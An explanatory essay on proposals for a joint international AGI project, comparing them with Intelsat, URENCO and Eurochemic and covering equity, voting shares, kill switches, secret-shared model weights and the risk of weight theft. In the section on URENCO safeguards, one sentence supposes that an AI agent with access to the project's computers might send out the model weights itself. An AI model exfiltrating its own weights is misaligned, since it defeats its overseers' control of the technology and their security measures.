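One success shows that such a project can work, but it is weak evidence of how often one would. Eurochemic's members also shared a technology that had commercial and strategic uses, and some of them later competed with their own company.

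MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that the United States gained more with partners than it would have alone. In an AGI project it could gain allied researchers and resources, more influence over how other countries develop AI, and greater legitimacy. Its allies would get access to the technology and some say in its use.

They add that founding a joint project is a chance to steer a technology, as when Intelsat chose geostationary satellites over the medium-orbit type that AT&T was developing. A joint AI project could similarly fund beneficial uses and prohibit dangerous ones. This lesson is weaker, because the American government already wanted geostationary satellites and could have required them in a purely national system.

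Intelsat is a more useful model for setting up a project quickly. The United States was in a hurry in 1964, partly because telephone companies planned to expand their transatlantic cables greatly by 1966, which might have made satellites unprofitable. So it negotiated with only a few countries and put off the permanent rules. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that an AGI project could start the same way, with a few founders who have full access to the technology and later members who have less. They accept that including China might reduce racing and the risk of war.

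Putting off the permanent rules suited both sides in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. With AGI, the leader's advantage might grow instead, and MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States might then be less willing to promise better terms. This is a problem for the allies too, since a promise to renegotiate is worth little to a country that will have less to bargain with by then. MacAskill's draft treaty would require the members to agree on permanent rules within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner, by which time the majority owner might hardly need its partners.

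### Who would own the project

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to producing advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that a few of the smaller democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did in 1963, so that they can bargain together.

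| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and investors would receive a matching share of the profits. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive rounds of training. It would divide half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among countries and the other half by population.

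A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large AI models without the project's permission and has not attacked a member, for example through hacking. Besides its equity, a country in good standing would get restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

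Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. Even India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive slightly less than 1 per cent from the reserved equity, so it would have to buy more to get a seat. The nine founding countries together have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill admits that this arrangement is unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI.

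Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization. MacAskill would also invite China, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not agree to that.

The project would contract development to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, much as Intelsat bought its satellites from outside manufacturers. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants this large lead so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

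For the same reason, members would have to restrict training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations. That is about fifty times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). The project would also check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research.

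### Could the United States decide everything alone?

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The draft treaty would require two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which are deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), choosing the company that develops it, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, and amending the treaty. Approving other members' training runs and changing the size above which those runs need approval are not on this list, so it seems the United States could do both alone.

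The United States could have two-thirds of the votes with only 52 per cent of the equity, because companies and individuals would get no votes for their equity. The more they buy, the larger the American share of the votes becomes. If they hold *c* per cent of the equity, the United States has 52/(100 − *c*) of the votes, which is exactly two-thirds when *c* = 22.

It is also unclear whether the 10 reserved points carry votes. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit only members get, which suggests that a country holding only reserved equity would have no such influence. If none of the reserved points carry votes, the American share of the votes is 52/(90 − *c*), and the United States reaches two-thirds at *c* = 12.

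| Points held by companies and individuals | US votes if reserved points vote | US votes if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 12 | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 22 | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| 23 | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The last row probably also describes the project on its first day. MacAskill does not explain how unsold equity would count in votes, but equity that nobody owns presumably has none. Until other governments bought some of the 23 points, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. To bring its share below two-thirds, they would have to buy more than 1 point if the reserved equity carries votes, or more than 11 if it doesn't.

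If governments bought all 23 points and the reserved equity carried votes, the founders would have 67 per cent of the vote, just enough for a major decision. The United States would then need the support of every other sizeable founder, or of some of the later buyers. Its power would depend heavily on who bought the shares, which nobody could know when signing the treaty.

In the main text of MacAskill's plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five others however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision, even if they held only a few percent of the equity between them. This rule protects the allies much better than the requirement for two-thirds of the votes does.

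However, the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out. Under the draft, major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought enough of the equity, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone. The omission is probably an oversight in an unfinished note, but it removes the most important limit on American power.

Intelsat avoided this problem, first by requiring 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's for important decisions and later by capping that member's vote at 40 per cent. Suppose the AI project adopted the same cap, with the United States holding 40 per cent of the votes and the eight other founders splitting the rest equally. Each of the eight would have 7.5 per cent, so the United States would need two of them for an ordinary decision and four for a major one.

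MacAskill gives the United States a majority on ordinary business because he considers its agreement essential and thinks it would not accept less, and because a majority allows quicker decisions. But one of his aims is that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Since the American majority would be permanent, the plan meets that aim only if the special protections hold.

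### Kill switches and divided weights

Voting rules matter only while the largest member obeys them, and MacAskill particularly fears that the United States might seize the project's data centres once it had AGI. He therefore proposes putting half of the computing capacity outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights.

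If any one founder could use the switches, New Zealand alone could stop the project, a much blunter veto than any at URENCO. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more flexible version. Each country would hold a secret key and periodically send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. With nine founders and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the work.

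The American government might refuse to let foreigners switch off its most important computers. The newsletter edition of MacAskill's plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, acknowledges this in a footnote and offers a milder alternative, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. But if each founder's share matched its equity, the United States would keep about 78 per cent of the chips even if all eight partners destroyed theirs.

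For the weights, MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method for splitting a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together and a smaller group learns nothing. The simplest case uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and three countries receive points on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*:

- The first country receives the point (1, 10).
- The second receives (2, 13).
- The third receives (3, 16).

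Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, which is the secret. One country alone has a single point, and a line through that point could cross the axis at any value, so the country learns nothing about the secret. Real systems do this with remainders after division by a large prime number. To require six holders instead of two, they replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. The founders would probably split the key that decrypts the weights, since the weights are very large.

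This would protect the stored copy well. But someone has to decrypt the model before running it, at least with ordinary hardware, and a government that controlled the building could try to copy the weights then. The kill switches could not undo the copying. They might work best as a deterrent, because the United States would lose a lot from a full shutdown if it had not yet made its own copy.

The draft treaty keeps the equal division of computing capacity between the United States and the other founders, but it does not mention switches or divided weights. An allied government would have good reason to refuse to sign until both protections were added.

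### Would the United States sign?

The United States, as the largest founder, would have to give up some control, but MacAskill thinks it would get enough in return. It would gain partners to share the cost, easier access to foreign researchers, and a more secure supply of chips. He expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum, the eight smaller founders would contribute about $150 billion, which is useful but much less than the $520 billion from the United States.

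The allies could also threaten the United States. The Netherlands and other suppliers could withhold chips or the machines that make them, or sell them to China. Governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products. MacAskill also lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres as possible threats. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

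He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would still control "the vast majority of what happens". That control makes the plan easier to sell in Washington but harder in Berlin or Tokyo, because the allies would be joining to limit American power. The protections that would persuade them are the ones most likely to put the Americans off.

American beliefs about AI would also affect the bargain. If political leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they will care mostly about sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, they will accept much larger sacrifices, and other countries' threats will become more plausible. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they are more likely to see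 AI as something closer to electricity or the internet.

### Too powerful or too slow?

According to Forethought, the disadvantages of a joint project depend on what would happen without it. If the United States would otherwise build AGI in a national project, foreign partners add checks and reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. If private companies would otherwise build it under regulation, a joint project concentrates power, because it would stop rival companies from training the largest models independently and none could overtake it if it behaved badly. It might also innovate less.

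The other main objection is that government bureaucracy could make the project slower and less competent, so that it fell behind its rivals or, in the worst case, lost control of its own AI. MacAskill's main hesitations are bureaucracy, the concentration of power and the novelty of the arrangement. He would limit bureaucracy by letting the United States decide most things alone, but that would concentrate power further. Requiring more partners to agree would spread power more widely but add bureaucracy.

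Adding partners also gives more people access to secrets. In a reply to readers of the 2025 paper, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest demanding strict security from contractors and sharing less technical information than Intelsat did. They also point out that countries inside the project would have less reason to develop advanced AI themselves, though membership in Eurochemic did not have a similar effect.

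MacAskill has become less convinced by the plan since he first wrote it. In notes to the newsletter edition, he gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI do what people intend. Either would weaken the case for a joint monopoly. He still tentatively thinks such a project is desirable, but does not plan to research it further.

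### Private shareholders instead of a treaty

Bostrom thinks ordinary companies with international shareholders would be easier to set up than an Intelsat for AGI. In his most detailed example, one American company sells shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments and citizens of rival countries. Some shares carry 1 vote, others 10 or 1,000, so that founders or cooperating countries can have more control without taking more of the profit. The company might also limit each country to a fifth of its shares.

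The company form already exists, so nobody has to wait for a treaty, and private investors can supply money that governments would struggle to find. Bostrom also argues that private ownership makes seizure less likely, because politically influential investors would oppose it. MacAskill's 2026 plan has some of these advantages, since companies and individuals can also invest in his project, but they would have no votes to protect their money.

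Bostrom claims that open shareholding would also be fairer than a purely American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal. He does not calculate a coefficient for an Intelsat-style project, which might spread the benefits further by reserving equity for every country.

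The American government would still have great power over such a company. It could forbid sales abroad, restrict foreigners' access to information and votes, or order the company to serve the government first, as it does with arms manufacturers. Bostrom wants the government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. He also acknowledges that other countries might regard an intergovernmental project as more legitimate than an American company, and that they would be more likely to receive their profits from it without American tax.

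### Partnerships led by Washington, or without it

Belfield, who also wants the United States to build AI with its allies, doubts that those allies would get votes. He thinks that consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution would each risk either gridlock or the American government being outvoted. He expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could complain or leave.

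His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which one American contractor leads and allied countries join in tiers according to how much they pay. Countries in higher tiers get more technology, more chances to bid for work and earlier delivery of aircraft. The AI project would begin with a pilot model, trained on chips that governments had ordered in advance, and expand only if the pilot went well. The computers would probably be in the United States, protected by its security services, and partner countries could either use the models remotely or receive the weights through licensed organisations.

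Belfield ranks such a partnership above both private and purely American projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other criteria, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The advantage in legitimacy is also hard to reconcile with partners having no vote, since their main response to a bad decision would be to withdraw. Withdrawal would be a serious threat only from a country with something irreplaceable, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips.

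*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Public AI Company that would combine the national efforts of Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and other "middle powers", without the United States. The model is Airbus, the aircraft manufacturer that European governments backed to compete with American firms. Each country would choose an organisation to take part, such as the French company Mistral or a public laboratory. The consortium would train large models, share computers and sell access through one service. The national organisations would adapt the models to local languages and run them in their own countries.

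Tan and colleagues expect governments to take a strong political interest in the consortium's decisions, and want its managers to follow customers' needs rather than political favour. They advise starting with four laboratories rather than twenty, and leave open whether these should merge, form a cooperative or keep much of their independence. Members would specialise, but the division of work could change as their abilities did. Arianespace had much less freedom to reassign work.

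The Public AI Company would first build demand for existing models that anyone may download, rather than start by training a leading model of its own, which might cost $2 billion. This is cautious and probably sensible, but it may not give members the independence they want. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht, a self-described critic of the idea that every country needs its own advanced AI, accepts that those who do want independence must compete at the frontier, and dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre".

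Other writers have proposed looser versions of the same idea. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* proposes a commercially driven European consortium with public computers. Public institutions would promise to place orders with it, much as the governments promised to prefer Ariane.

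### Have governments taken up any of these plans?

Official interest seems to have been modest. In 2024 Belfield cited a report that the European Commission was considering proposals to spend 100 billion euros on AI research over five to seven years, but those proposals drew on CERN rather than on a company. Public AI, which promotes the Airbus plan, claimed in September 2025 that it was informing discussions with policymakers and national laboratories and that its team was "incubating" the idea. It is unclear whether any government has since gone beyond discussion.

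Companies have also made cross-border deals without a treaty. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, made one with Aleph Alpha, a German company. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, April 2026) links Cohere's expansion to several governments' efforts to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Such deals can combine staff and customers, but they do not give governments votes or a shared veto.

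Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) recommends a less ambitious course than a joint frontier company. It advises middle powers to keep their valuable partnerships and build enough capacity to preserve a choice between the United States and China, without trying to match either country in every part of the AI industry.

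## What makes AI a harder case than satellites or uranium?

When Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962, nobody was selling telephone calls by satellite. AT&T planned to, but it had no satellite customers to lose, and Congress let it and the other telephone companies hold half of Comsat's shares. A joint AI company would enter a market that private companies already dominate. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised money earlier that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh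 funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

### What governments could do about existing companies

Governments could buy a developer, hire one, license them all, or take one over by law.

| Option | What governments would control | What they would not control |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a majority of the shares | The board, the managers and the models | Staff who resign, and competing developers |
| Contract out development | The models they pay for, if the contract provides for it | The contractor's staff, methods and other business |
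| License training and releases | Whether a company may go ahead | Profits and most of the company's plans |
| Nationalise | What the company owns, but only for one government | Staff who resign, and competing developers |

Buying half of Anthropic at its first closing price would cost about $875 billion, before any premium to persuade shareholders to sell. The $150 billion that eight smaller founders would contribute to MacAskill's $1 trillion project would buy less than 9 per cent of the company. Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company has committed to pay nearly $900 billion for computing, and the new owners would take on those commitments too.

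MacAskill would contract out development instead. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would own the resulting models and other intellectual property, and could transfer the commercial rights to a company only by a two-thirds vote. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. The company would therefore want a great deal in return for giving up the rights to its best models. Companies that lost the bidding might object even more, because they could no longer train their largest models without permission. To make the plan more acceptable to business, MacAskill would let companies invest, and his draft invites those worth more than $1 trillion to join. Anthropic and OpenAI would both now qualify, though neither would get a vote.

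Licensing would cost governments the least. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the American government should have the power to block training or releases. He also suggested that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The companies would stay private, and the government would have a veto somewhat like the one URENCO's governments have over exports. But other countries would get no say and no share of the profits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that large companies can afford such rules and startups can't. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight, there were still no new laws.

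A government could also hold a "golden share", which would let it veto company decisions that threaten public safety. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions this idea alongside non-voting shares that would pass some AI profits to citizens. If a treaty gave several governments golden shares in one developer, the arrangement would somewhat resemble URENCO, which the German government supervises without owning a stake.

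Nationalisation would put an AI developer under one government, so allies would still need a treaty to get anything from it. Kim points to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that expanded American government control over hydroelectric power after Congress refused to let Henry Ford take over a federal dam and factories. But the government already owned the dam and factories, and taking a listed company from its shareholders would be much harder. Some American politicians are at least willing to have the government own part of such companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) complains that people who used to denounce socialism now favour federal stakes in private firms.

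Buying or nationalising a company would not stop its staff from leaving. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic five years ago, and investors now value it above OpenAI. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, so many can afford to resign. MacAskill's plan would partly solve this problem, because people who left could not legally train a very large model in another member country without the project's approval. He also thinks an international project would attract researchers who would be reluctant to work for one run by the US government alone, and would make them more willing to accept strict security.

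MacAskill and Hadshar concede that governments know much less about AI than they did about satellites. NASA and the Pentagon developed much of the early satellite technology, and the American government owned all the country's rockets. Private companies now own almost all the specialised chips that AI needs. Governments might therefore have to hire experts quickly before they could run a joint project or even supervise a contractor properly. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to get more involved as AI's energy use, military importance and safety risks grow. The developers' own requests for regulation support this expectation, but regulation would involve governments much less than joint ownership would.

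### How much money would a joint company need?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). That is about $2 billion a day, roughly the total Comsat raised from its share sale, in today's money.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Comsat's share sale, in today's money | 2 |
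| Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 | 107 |
| Capital spending by the four companies in 2026 | 720–740 |
| OpenAI's valuation, November 2026 | 1,250 |
| Anthropic's valuation, 19 November 2026 | 1,750 |

The four companies' spending also pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so a joint AI project would not have to match all of it. But it would still need far more than the $200 million, at 1964 prices, that Intelsat's founders expected their whole system to cost. MacAskill's estimate of $1 trillion for a single training run by 2030 is more than the four companies together plan to invest this year, and he admits that putting so much into one project might be politically difficult.

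Governments have less financial influence over AI than they had over URENCO, which depended on taxpayers for its first decade. AI developers can raise large sums privately, including from abroad. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in Anthropic. Foreign investors can therefore already share in the profits without a treaty, though this doesn't give their governments the power over the technology that a joint company might.

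Private money may be getting scarcer. Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. OpenAI cut its fundraising target for this autumn from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. If investors lose patience, developers may become more interested in public money and more willing to accept its conditions.

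MacAskill also thinks governments could help by commissioning power stations, relaxing planning rules for data centres, and promising to buy large numbers of chips years in advance so that manufacturers can safely expand. A joint company could offer all this as part of a bargain, but governments could do the same for private developers without owning them.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the size of the AI market should make agreement easier. They put satellite communications at about $23 billion today and AI at more than $600 billion, so even a small share of an AI venture could be worth a lot to an ally. But a larger market also gives the strongest country more reason to keep it for itself.

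### How quickly does the leading model change?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Governments took about two years to found Intelsat. At the recent rate, the lead in AI would change about fifteen times during a negotiation of that length, and about ten more times if ratification took sixteen months, as it did for the Treaty of Almelo.

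This count somewhat exaggerates the turnover. A company can overtake itself, as OpenAI did this spring when it released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. Some leads are also too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but Epoch's uncertainty range for both is about 158 to 170.

The gap between countries is more relevant to a treaty. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. The best models that anyone may download have lagged the leading closed ones by about four months since January (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). If these gaps persist, models as good as the one that leads when talks begin will be freely available long before the governments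 sign.

Contracting out would solve part of this problem. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the governments signed the Intelsat agreement, so the negotiations didn't hold up its construction. AI companies could also keep working during talks, and the project could then hire one of the leading companies. Several are close to each other in capability, so it might not matter much which one the project hired.

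However, the companies would work privately during those two years and might build the systems that the treaty was supposed to govern. A contractor would also have more power over the project than Intelsat's satellite manufacturers had. Those manufacturers handed over finished satellites that worked for years, whereas an AI project would depend on its contractor's staff for repeated training and testing. Under the draft treaty, replacing a contractor that had fallen behind would take two-thirds of the votes. The project could hire two or three companies and let them compete, but more people would then know its secrets.

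MacAskill's answer is the ban on large training runs outside the project. With it, the project's contractor would not have to keep overtaking other companies in member countries. If China stayed out, it could continue its own large runs. He also wants people to work out the details of a treaty now, so that governments could act quickly if political opinion suddenly changed. A draft would save some time, but governments would still have to negotiate votes and control, the hardest parts of the Intelsat talks.

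Rules that slowed every developer would help more. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days between models, which is longer than most models now stay at the top. The wait would make a two-year negotiation less damaging, but only if developers outside the United States accepted a similar delay.

### Which URENCO safeguards would protect model weights?

Someone who steals centrifuge designs still has to build or buy the machines. Khan left the Netherlands with designs and knowledge of suppliers, but Pakistan then had to order thousands of special tubes, which gave other governments a chance to notice. Someone who steals model weights can use the model as soon as they have enough suitable chips to run it.

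Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the copy would take more than 18 days, giving security staff time to spot the theft. The connection could still send customers about 400 answers of 500 words every second. The limit would not stop an employee who could change it or carry the weights out on a storage drive.

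Hosting without access works well for ordinary customers. They can send questions to a model over the internet without seeing its weights, much as a power company can buy reactor fuel without seeing a centrifuge. But a competitor can use a model's answers to train its own, a method called distillation, while a buyer of reactor fuel can't learn from it how to build a centrifuge.

Hosting is less secure when the computers are in a partner country, as half of them would be under MacAskill's plan, because the host could try to copy the decrypted weights. URENCO's suppliers could punish a dishonest host by refusing it spare parts, but a host that had copied the weights could run them without further help.

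Security clearance carries over to AI more directly. A joint project could vet its staff, give only a few of them access to the model weights, and apply the same rules to contractors, where URENCO's protection failed. Excluding citizens of countries outside the project would rule out many researchers, though, because AI developers hire from many countries, including China and India. Vetting also wouldn't cover an AI agent with access to the project's computers, which might be able to send out the weights itself.

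Requiring government consent for exports helps control chips, which someone has to manufacture and ship, but does little to protect model weights, because theft bypasses licensing. The draft treaty would let member countries buy the most advanced chips, while non-members in good standing would get only restricted access to the models. A thief without chips would struggle to run a stolen model for many users or train a better one. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a country may already have enough to run a stolen one.

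Inspectors can measure whether uranium has gone missing, but the same kind of accounting would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Computer logs can record who opened the file, if the thief cannot alter them. The rule that a country must promptly report a loss is still worth having, but it helps only if somebody notices the loss.

A stolen model would also lose its value faster than a centrifuge design. Khan's network was still supplying centrifuge technology to Libya in the early 2000s, more than 25 years after he left the Netherlands. At the current pace, freely available models might match a stolen one within months. But a joint monopoly's weights would be worth much more to a thief, because the monopoly would deliberately build a large lead and restrict other developers.

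### Would a multinational project leak more?

MacAskill accepts that involving more countries could make information harder to protect. If nine countries had access to the weights, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak that year would be about 17 per cent.

Without a joint project, however, several companies would hold the weights of advanced models. If, to use invented numbers, five companies each had a 4 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. A joint project could therefore leak less than private development if it were well protected and replaced several poorly protected developers. MacAskill hopes for something like this, since governments might provide better security than companies do. He does not claim the same advantage over a purely American government project,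 which would have fewer participants.

Partners do not all need the same access, and MacAskill and Hadshar would give later members less of the technology than founders would get. They note that trust would be easier if only the Five Eyes countries were members, since these already have ways of sharing secrets. The four other founders in MacAskill's later plan could receive votes, profits and part of the encryption key without holding readable weights, but only if the project had no data centres in their territory.

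American law might limit the sharing of AI technology even if the project's treaty did not. MacAskill and Hadshar report that Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite systems because of American arms-export rules. Similar rules for AI would reduce leaks. But European governments joined Intelsat partly to get its technology, and allies asked to pay for an AI project would probably want its technology too.
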